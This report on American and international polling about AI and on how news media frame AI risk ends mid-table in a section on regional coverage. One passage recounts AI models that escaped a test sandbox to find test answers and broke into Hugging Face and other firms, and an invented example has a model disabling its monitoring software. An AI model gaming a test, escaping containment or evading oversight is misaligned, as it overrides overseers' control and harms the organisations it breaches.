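# Public opinion and media framing of AI risk, and what mixed feelings about AI companies mean for campaigners

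## How opinion, news coverage and campaigning on AI are connected

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of everyday argument after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone with a web browser could use. Pollsters have since asked people about AI many times, and the answers tend to be mixed. CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that Americans are hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs, and would rather slow the technology than stop it.

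Few people have seen the inside of an AI company, a firm that develops the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Most people therefore learn about the risks from news reports, social media, campaigners and their own use of chatbots. Campaigners in turn need journalists to reach an audience. Some campaigners want a pause, which would halt the development of more capable models, usually until developers meet stated safety conditions. Others would accept a slowdown, which would only reduce the pace of development.

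### Frames and framing effects

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a news story or a campaign message selects and stresses. Take an invented case. A company called Halden AI starts selling a model that does most of a junior accountant's work. Halden's own testers twice saw the model switch off the software that monitored it. The company will offer its shares to the public next week. Three reporters could open their stories as follows, and all three would be accurate:

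- Jobs: "School-leavers hoping to train as accountants may find no one hiring, after Halden AI put a model on sale that does most of a trainee's work."
- Extinction: "A model that switched off its own monitoring went on sale today, alarming scientists who fear that AI could one day escape human control and kill everyone."
- Corporate greed: "A week before its founders stand to make billions on the stock market, Halden AI began selling a model that its own testers had caught evading oversight."

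A reader of the story about job losses has reason to think about retraining and unemployment pay, while someone who read only the story about corporate greed would be more likely to think of fines.

A framing effect is a change in people's opinion caused by which aspect of an issue a message stresses. In *Framing Theory* (2007) the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman explain it with a simple model, in which an attitude is a weighted sum of beliefs:

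attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

Each v is how good or bad a person judges the thing to be in one respect, and each w is how much weight the person gives that respect at the time. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a nurse rates AI at +4 for medical research and −4 for jobs. With equal weights, her attitude is 0. If an article about redundancies raises the weight on jobs to 0.75, her attitude becomes (0.25 × 4) + (0.75 × −4) = −2. She now tells a pollster that she dislikes AI, although her two ratings haven't changed.

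Researchers detect such an effect by giving different versions of a message to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. The Halden stories would make a poor experiment because each opening contains facts that the others leave out. A reader who came away more hostile might have responded to the emphasis or to the facts.

### Ambivalence and the middle of the scale

The nurse is ambivalent because she holds both favourable and unfavourable views of the same thing. A bus driver who rates AI at 0 for medicine and 0 for jobs is neutral, and no change of emphasis will alter his overall view, since a weighted sum of zeros is always zero. A student who has never thought about AI has no opinion, and may adopt the first one they read in a headline.

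Three people may answer "neither" when a survey asks whether their view of AI is favourable, unfavourable or neither. A nurse may choose it because her strong feelings for and against AI cancel out, a driver because he has no feelings about it, and a student because she wants to get to the next question. A "don't know" option identifies the student if she is willing to admit she doesn't know. Distinguishing the nurse from the driver takes two separate questions, one on the strength of a person's favourable thoughts (P) and one on the strength of their unfavourable thoughts (N). The psychologists Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin proposed in 1995 to combine the answers as (P + N)/2 − |P − N|. If each answer is on a scale from 0 to 4, the nurse scores 4, the driver 0, and an enthusiast with no doubts −2.

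Survey wording can help a little. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, has for years let people answer that they are "equally concerned and excited" about AI. That answer describes the nurse well, but the driver has no better option. The difference matters in practice to a campaigner because an ambivalent public can shift when the emphasis of the news shifts, and shift back the following month.

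### Who answers the survey

The reliability of a survey also depends on how the pollster found the respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population, for instance by telephone number or address, and can therefore estimate the error that comes from asking only some of them. With 1,000 respondents and opinion evenly split, this margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way; with 100 it is about 10. An opt-in panel consists of people who chose to join, often for small rewards. It is much cheaper, and polling firms such as YouGov weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education. However, weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. People who enjoy filling in online questionnaires may well use chatbots more than other people do, which could skew a survey about chatbots. Most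 of the people whom pollsters approach for a random sample never answer, and the published margin of error does not account for that.

### Agenda-setting and salience

News coverage may also affect opinion in a way that has little to do with framing. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) compared what voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought important with what the news had covered during the US presidential campaign in the autumn of 1968. McCombs and Shaw picked names at random from the voter rolls and interviewed 100 people who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked each person to name the two or three things that the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were talking about. They also sorted the political news in the newspapers, magazines and television bulletins that served the town into 15 categories, and measured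 how much prominent coverage each issue received.

The correlation between prominent coverage of the main issues and voters' judgments of their importance was 0.967, where 1 would be perfect agreement. McCombs and Shaw then looked separately at the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the coverage of their favoured party. This is not what we would expect if people noticed mainly the news about their own side.

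Agenda-setting is this influence of coverage on which issues people consider important. McCombs and Shaw quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". The two researchers acknowledged that their Chapel Hill figures do not establish this influence. The figures cover only a handful of issues in one town, and the correlation was much weaker for some outlets, at 0.30 for both *Time* and *Newsweek*. Editors may have been following their readers' worries, or both groups may have been reacting to the war in Vietnam.

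Agenda-setting changes salience, which is how important people consider an issue relative to others. Salience differs from worry, since a person may be very worried about earthquakes and still vote based on taxes.

Agenda-setting and framing overlap in practice. Researchers who began by counting issues later studied which attributes of an issue the news emphasises, and Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) accept that this brought their work closer to the study of framing. Coverage of AI shows why the two belong together, since one newspaper may associate AI with fraud and another with electricity bills. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets prioritise different AI risks. Drawing on political science, they also list what makes a subject a political issue: opposed positions on it, intense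 coverage, and a public that thinks it matters. People took opposed positions on AI early, and intense coverage has come in bursts. It is still disputed whether enough of the public thinks AI matters.

### How AI risk reached the public, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter framed the risks of AI in several ways, including propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control over civilisation. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, and no major company paused.

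Those same three executives did sign the statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released at the end of May. It was one sentence long, listed the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and proposed no remedy. Extinction risk here means the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans; the broader term "existential risk" also covers a permanent loss of human control. Earlier that month Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton's warning had no public backlash against AI to build on. ChatGPT was a few months old, and most coverage expressed astonishment.

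In 2025, news stories linked AI harm to named victims. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Megan Garcia of Florida was already suing another chatbot company, Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son in 2024. In September 2025 Raine's father and Garcia testified before a US Senate subcommittee, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the same month. No court had ruled on who was to blame, but politicians could respond to bereaved parents without taking a view on the future of AI.

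By the spring of 2026, the debate about AI also covered the land and electricity used by data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Companies were building them rapidly, and according to the opinion trackers that Lichtenberg cites, opposition to them became the majority view in February and March.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous program had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models were responsible, one recently released and the other stronger and still unreleased. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with their usual safeguards removed. On one test, the models looked for existing answers instead of solving the problem. Without being told to, they got out of the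 test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to take the answers. OpenAI did not notice for several days, and the models broke into other companies as well. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that several of its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, beginning as early as April.

The damage appears to have been limited. The Center for AI Safety treats the affair as evidence that companies cannot reliably contain their models and that the models pursue goals in ways nobody intended. This is a campaigning organisation's interpretation, but the facts behind it came largely from the companies themselves. On 18 July, two days after the news broke, a conservative group called Humans First held 142 protests about data centers across 42 states. Ten days later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a letter asking the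 US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Public alarm peaked in the second week of September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. PBS News Hour opened its evening programme with the subject, the kind of placement that McCombs and Shaw counted as major coverage. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". According to the newsletter *AI 185 preference cascade*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, which drew more attention.

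This alarm spread when earlier ones had not, and the two explanations for why have different consequences for campaigners. The newsletter's title refers to a "preference cascade," in which people who already feared AI found that they could safely admit it. Lichtenberg instead uses Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade," in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Lichtenberg also suggests that anger about data centers had prepared the audience. The concern should outlast the headlines if people were voicing old fears, but it may fade with them if repetition produced it. View counts rise in either case, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

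Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, wrote that AI risk had soared in "public salience". Public attention had certainly soared, but it is doubtful that salience in the stricter sense of importance to voters had. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI. In October, a *New York Times*/Siena poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote. That question accepts only one answer, however, and an issue can become much more important to voters without becoming anyone's top issue.

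### Where campaigners disagree

The people who warn about AI have never been a single camp. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. Two of their disagreements affect everything a campaign says and does.

Campaigners disagree over what to warn people about. Some put extinction first. Others start from harms that are already occurring or close at hand, such as job loss, harm to children, surveillance and the local costs of data centers. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes and rejects the complaint that every inch of newspaper space given to human extinction leaves an inch less for plagiarism and water use. This claim about agenda-setting holds only if the two subjects compete for attention. Worry about one might equally increase worry about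 the other.

The other disagreement concerns the companies, whose own leaders give some of the direst warnings. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, describe a choice between persuading developers to stop advancing their models and making sure that the developers with the best reputation for responsibility stay ahead. In November 2026, their own organisation led a public statement on the risks that Anthropic was taking, and more than 1,000 people have signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Each campaign has to decide what to warn people about and how to treat the companies, and neither decision settles the other. Someone who talks only about extinction may want Anthropic to win the race, while someone who talks only about electricity bills may refuse to talk to any AI company.

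## What people say about AI and the companies that build it

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, however pollsters ask the question. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) gathered five recent surveys for the statistics website Our World in Data, leaving out every poll that used an opt-in panel. To show why, Roser cites an opt-in poll in which one in five American adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Only 3% did so when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel. Of the five pollsters, Quinnipiac University called random telephone numbers, and the other four used online panels recruited through random invitations, mostly by post.

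In the table below, the Pew figures come from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the Gallup figures come from its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The Annenberg figures come from a February and March survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, published by the University of Pennsylvania. Roser used a later Annenberg survey with 1,320 respondents. The table gives only the two ends of the scale for the Ipsos poll, which was conducted for ABC News and *The Washington Post*.

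| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Harm or good to society | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | none offered | 34% |
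| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 | Effect on the United States over ten years | 42% | 32% | 17% |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | – | 2% "extremely good" |

The size of the positive group depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. Gallup let them say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and about half did. Quinnipiac offered no such answer, and the share who saw more good than harm was nearly four times Gallup's. The two questions also covered different subjects, so the middle answer may not explain the whole gap. Pew's 9% counts only Americans whose excitement about AI outweighs their concern, not everyone who sees some good in it.

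Pew first asked its question in 2021, when 37% were more concerned than excited, 45% felt both equally and 18% were more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The comparison with 2021 is not exact, because that year Pew began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs".

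Other pollsters found more movement recently. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, it rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac had all finished these interviews before the Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026, so neither the break-in nor the September alarm can explain the negative views they recorded. This fits the idea that the September alarm gave people a chance to express fears they already had, although people can think AI does more harm than good without fearing extinction.

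### Hopes for medicine and fears for jobs

The AI company Anthropic (2026) commissioned the largest survey of Americans' hopes and fears about AI. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It drew them from its opt-in panel, set quotas in each state and weighted the answers by age, gender, education and race. The published margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, but a large sample doesn't remove the bias that an opt-in panel can introduce.

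Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Of these respondents, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, 36% chose helping people with disabilities, and 23% each chose technological progress and making life easier. Therapy and relief from loneliness came last.

Anthropic measured fears differently. People saw 20 possible harms, marked each one that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose one of the top four points, from "somewhat worried" up, as "worried". By that generous count, 64% were worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. For 17 of the 20 harms, most people were "not worried". Respondents could name only three hopes but any number of fears, so the 48% and the 64% don't show that fear is more common than hope.

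People can also name a cure for cancer as what they most want from AI without expecting AI to produce one. But medicine also stood out when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about expectations, with 57% expecting AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries. Of the six other areas in the survey, government effectiveness ranked highest, at 24%. Only 19% expected AI to help the economy, and 14% expected it to help with household utility bills.

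People are much less keen on AI in patient care. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% are uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% are comfortable. About half expect it to damage the relationship between patients and doctors. Quinnipiac asked people what they would want if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the tool alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. People want the cures that AI companies promise, but their enthusiasm for AI in research doesn't extend to AI in their own treatment.

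People's answers about AI and jobs depend on whose jobs the pollster asks about, and most workers seem to expect AI to take someone else's. In a Gallup poll, 79% said AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, and 71% told Pew the same about the next twenty. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Konduparty, 53% worried that AI could put them or a relative in their household out of work. Among employed people, 41% told Annenberg they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours. In a Quinnipiac poll, 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

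### Torn individuals or a divided public

Headline poll figures would look much the same whether half the country loved AI and half hated it, or everyone had mixed feelings. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how many people hold both views, which pollsters rarely publish. We can, however, calculate limits on that number. If A% of people agree with one statement and B% with another, the share who agree with both is at least A + B − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of A and B.

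*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 U.S. adults, conducted through a commercial online panel in October 2025. In it, 45.4% agreed that scientific and technical uses of AI will improve the average person's life, and 69.5% agreed that these uses will have harmful unintended outcomes. If the same people answered both items, between 14.9% and 45.4% of them agreed with both. The lower bound is the amount by which the two figures together exceed 100%, and the upper bound assumes that everyone who expected better lives also expected harm. These two figures alone can't narrow the range.

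Two other questions in the same survey come closer to measuring ambivalence properly. Eom and colleagues asked how risky AI will be for society and, separately, how beneficial. On five-point scales, 85.6% of respondents called AI at least somewhat risky and 75.0% called it at least somewhat beneficial. Between 60.6% and 75.0% must therefore have said both, so by this test a clear majority of individuals are ambivalent.

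Their ambivalence may be only mild, however. The most popular answer to both questions was "somewhat". If we count only the top two points on each scale, 48.6% of Americans see serious risk and 25.5% see serious benefit. These add up to less than 100%, so the share who are strongly ambivalent could be anywhere from zero to 25.5%.

Feelings give a different picture from judgments. In its March telephone survey, Quinnipiac asked everyone how excited they were about AI and then how concerned. It found 35% very or somewhat excited and 80% very or somewhat concerned, which puts the overlap between 15% and 35%. Quinnipiac also broke down both answers by how much people said they knew about AI, and applying the same arithmetic within each group raises the lower limit:

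| Knowledge of AI | Share of adults | Excited | Concerned | Both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 14% | 44% | 79% | 23% |
| A good amount | 31% | 44% | 83% | 27% |
| Just some | 34% | 37% | 83% | 20% |
| Hardly anything | 19% | 12% | 70% | 0% |

Weighting the last column by the size of each group gives (0.14 × 23) + (0.31 × 27) + (0.34 × 20) ≈ 18%. At least 18% of adults, or roughly half of those excited about AI, are therefore also concerned about it. But between 45% and 62% of adults are concerned without being excited. Even at the low end of that range, they outnumber the people who feel both.

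The Wisconsin and Quinnipiac results are compatible, because many people think AI is useful without being happy about it. In the Annenberg survey, for instance, 57% of adults expected AI to help medical research and 17% expected it to be good for the country, so at least 40% expected the first but not the second. A campaigner will contradict these people's beliefs by saying that AI is worthless, but not by saying that it is going badly.

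Some survey questions seem to capture mixed feelings but don't. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adults between 31 March and 2 April 2026 and let them choose as many words as they liked for how they felt about advances in AI. The most common answers were "cautious" (54%), "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%). These add up to 139%, so many people chose more than one of them, but a person who is both cautious and concerned does not have mixed feelings.

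### What "concerned" about human survival means

In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In reply, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair if "a risk" includes a very small one.

The question measures worry, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A parent may be very concerned about a house fire and still think one improbable. Likewise, someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 1% could sensibly answer "very concerned", and so could someone who puts it at 60%. The words "could potentially" make it even easier to express concern, because a respondent has to accept only that the threat is possible.

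Some people may also have been reporting their general mood. When Quinnipiac asked about AI in March without mentioning human survival, 38% were very concerned too. In Anthropic's survey, where people could choose among fears, fewer were worried about AI "going rogue" than about criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. The 73% still shows that most Americans are willing to say the possibility troubles them, but a pollster would have to ask for a probability to learn how many expect it to happen.

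### Trust in the companies and their leaders

Anthropic also asked survey respondents whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Independent experts came first with 43%, followed by the federal government and international bodies with 20% each, state and local government with 19%, and AI companies with 15%. An AI company has no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of AI companies, so this result is more persuasive than it would be from a campaign group. But the question was about power rather than honesty, and a person could think OpenAI is truthful and still not want it to decide what happens to everyone's job. Companies also scored only slightly below government, and four in five people didn't choose the federal government, so distrust of companies won't necessarily turn into trust in government.

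Pew asked a broader question of 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* puts the figure at 59%, the same as in 2024. Gallup asked about businesses in general, which include banks and supermarkets as well as AI companies such as OpenAI, and found that 27% of people trust them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

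Americans trust hardly anyone on this subject, so it is easy to make too much of these numbers. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) subtracted the share who distrust each party from the share who trust it. The result was positive only for people themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5). It was negative for everyone else on the list, including news organisations and AI companies, though AI companies did not score lowest. Similarly, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons are not fans of AI companies, but YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular.

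Young Americans tend not to trust the men who run or finance AI companies. In August 2026, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir did worst, with 81% choosing "don't trust". The figure was 79% for the investor Peter Thiel, 71% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 70% for Elon Musk and 69% for Sam Altman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, but only 35% trusted him.

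Campaigners deciding whether to treat one AI company differently from the rest would benefit from knowing whether the public does, but most polls don't measure this. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) is a single question from 13 November about the leaders of "major AI companies" as a group. Someone who admires Anthropic's chief executive but strongly dislikes Musk can't express both views in one answer.

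The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations, does rate firms individually. John Gerzema, who heads The Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) in May that the reputations of all AI firms except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". The Washington Times (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats rated the firms about equally in 2024, but that Republicans rated them much more favourably by 2026. So the public does distinguish between AI firms in at least one way, along party lines. This gives some indication of who likes Anthropic compared with its rivals, but being an exception to the shift doesn't mean a firm is widely liked, or even widely known. In Pew's February survey, at most about one adult in ten had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

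### Party, age, sex, income and use

Democrats and Republicans differ more in how much they worry about AI than in whether they worry. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and about one in ten in each party were mainly excited. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, but 49% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap during the September alarm, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

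Republicans only recently became more confident than Democrats in AI and the companies that build it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* compares a July 2026 online survey of a non-random sample of 5,154 adults with one from late 2024. The share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Pew's random samples show the same reversal. Lack of confidence in AI companies rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Lack of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI changed more, rising 20 points among Democrats and falling nine among Republicans.

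Between the two sets of surveys, a Republican president who favours the industry replaced a Democrat. The likeliest explanation is that some people now judge AI partly by who is in charge of it. If so, their views could reverse again after another change of president. But Republicans have not become more favourable to the industry in every way. Gallup found that their trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41% to 35% in one year, the largest drop in any political group.

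Young adults' views have changed the most. In 2021, 31% of Americans under 30 told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI; that rose to 39% by 2024 and 55% by June 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, the figure peaked at 59% in 2023 and has since fallen to 47%. Gallup found a similar shift among the young, with the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% now. In a poll for *The Economist* in May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older adults to expect economic gains that benefit everyone, and also more likely to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on. That looks like ambivalence, although the two answers may come partly from different young people.

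Young adults are also the heaviest users. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over, yet the younger group was more pessimistic about the effect on society. This counts against the idea that people will stop worrying once they have tried the technology. Comparisons based on people's experience with AI fit that idea better. Anthropic found that 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never use it. In a March 2026 poll, YouGov found that 62% of those who had seen AI used but never tried it expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults.

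Using AI may reassure people, or people who already liked AI may have started using it first. Anthropic concedes the second possibility for its heaviest users, who are disproportionately young, male, urban and educated. The trend over time favours the second explanation. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% in Quinnipiac's polls, and pessimism rose too. By the summer of 2026, 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey described themselves as worried, compared with half of all adults.

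Women are more pessimistic about AI than men, although about the same share use chatbots. In February, Pew asked people what effect AI would have on them personally over the next 20 years. Among women, 33% expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one. Men were almost evenly split, with 27% expecting a negative effect and 29% a positive one.

Income matters at least as much. Among adults with upper incomes, 34% expected AI to be good for them personally and 24% expected it to be bad. Among those with lower incomes, 17% expected it to be good and 32% bad, and more than a quarter were unsure. Better-off people have reason to expect a share of the gains. But although education usually goes with income, people with postgraduate degrees in Anthropic's survey were nearly ten points more likely to fear job loss than those with a high school education or less.

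### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI compared with people in other countries. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports medians of 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% mainly excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The shares were lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%), according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact*.

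In 15 of the 25 countries, the most common answer was "equally concerned and excited", and in no country was it "more excited". A campaign that works on a mostly worried American public may therefore need different wording in South Korea. Some people who gave the mixed answer may know little about AI. In the median country, 14% of adults had heard nothing at all about it, according to IT-Online's report on the same survey.

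Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation, finds that majorities in most countries think the benefits of AI outweigh its drawbacks. Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic, while North America and Europe are more sceptical. This result and the apparently contrary one above can both be right, because people may judge a technology useful without feeling excited about it, as in the American surveys, and the report also finds that nervousness is growing.

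Much of the world agrees with Americans, at least about work. In Pew's newest international survey, which covers 37 countries, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports widespread pessimism about AI's effects on both employment and economic inequality.

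## How journalists have framed AI risk

Americans worry about AI more than people in most other countries do, and North American newspapers also draw more pessimistic conclusions about it. To test whether the coverage causes the worry, researchers first need a way to count frames.

### How researchers measure frames

Many researchers start from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in 1993 that framing an issue means promoting a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. In the invented Halden story about corporate greed, the problem is a model that evades oversight, the cause is the founders' wish to get rich, and the implied moral judgment is that they behaved recklessly. Two readers are more likely to agree on each of these points than on the vaguer question of what the story is "about".

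A good method is reliable, meaning that another team would get the same result, and valid, meaning that the result reflects the frame. The methods that Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) review in *Computational frame analysis revisited* tend to be better at one than the other. Trained readers with a written codebook can catch irony and implication, but they are slow and may find the frames they expected. A computer that tallies words from a list gives the same total every time, but it counts "low-risk investment" as a mention of risk. Models that ignore word order cannot tell "AI will cure people, not kill them" from "AI will kill people, not cure them".

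Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take context into account, and several recent studies of AI news use them. Kunjar and colleagues tested some of these models using 3,314 articles from American coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. Human coders consistently outperformed them, and so did smaller, simpler models on some tasks. Studies that use a language model therefore deserve more trust when the researchers have compared its answers with those of human readers.

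### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, reviewed earlier research and found that most studies judged past news coverage of AI positive overall, especially on business, healthcare and education. The more negative stories concerned bias, lost jobs, war and loss of control. Much of this research drew on *The New York Times*, so it may not represent the coverage most people read.

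Ryazanov and colleagues studied 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published between the end of May 2022 and the end of May 2023. ChatGPT came out halfway through that year. Software labelled the 49,120 sentences about AI by the type of situation each described. Linguists call these types "semantic frames", a narrower use of the word "frame". For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI images is labelled "Warning", with the artists as the speaker. The researchers counted such sentences before and after the launch to see how often the news presented AI as something people warn about.

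One study found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Experts and political leaders became more central to the coverage, and AI became more closely associated with danger. The tenfold figure may be somewhat too high because one of the search terms was "ChatGPT", which could match very little before the product existed. Google, which supplied the articles, may also favour recent pages.

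It is also unclear how much of the darker tone was due to ChatGPT. In the same six months, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter and Geoffrey Hinton left Google, so journalists had new warnings to report as well as a new product. Ryazanov and colleagues say they have not established a cause.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024 and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They describe three main disputes about AI: how developers should build it, whether to see it as a tool or as something like a mind, and how to use it morally, in particular whether to slow its development down or speed it up. Campaigners for a slowdown therefore didn't have to introduce the idea in 2026.

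### Are American newspapers hard on AI, or on everything?

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (October 2026) compared AI news in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They began with 48,201 articles that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence", published by 12 English-language outlets between 1 January 2022 and 9 September 2024. The North American outlets were *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Canada's *The Globe and Mail*.

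The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the three central topics of each article and kept the 8,924 articles for which it listed AI. The rejected articles mentioned AI only in passing or had turned up by accident, as stories about Air India did. The researchers drew 1,000 of these per region as a comparison group.

Piper and Pearman then used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to summarise the moral of each story in one sentence and condense that moral into a few keywords. For the Halden story about accountants, the moral might be "Progress should not leave young workers behind", with the keywords "fairness" and "responsibility". They also used the models to label each article negative, neutral or positive. They counted a story as cautionary if at least one of its keywords was on a list of 13, including "risk", "safety", "privacy" and "accountability".

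Morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias were more common in North American stories, while morals about progress, prosperity and cooperation were more common elsewhere. But this pattern looks different depending on the comparison group. The table gives the estimated share of negative stories, adjusted for differences between the two models and between versions of the instructions.

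| Region | Stories about AI | Comparison stories |
|---|---|---|
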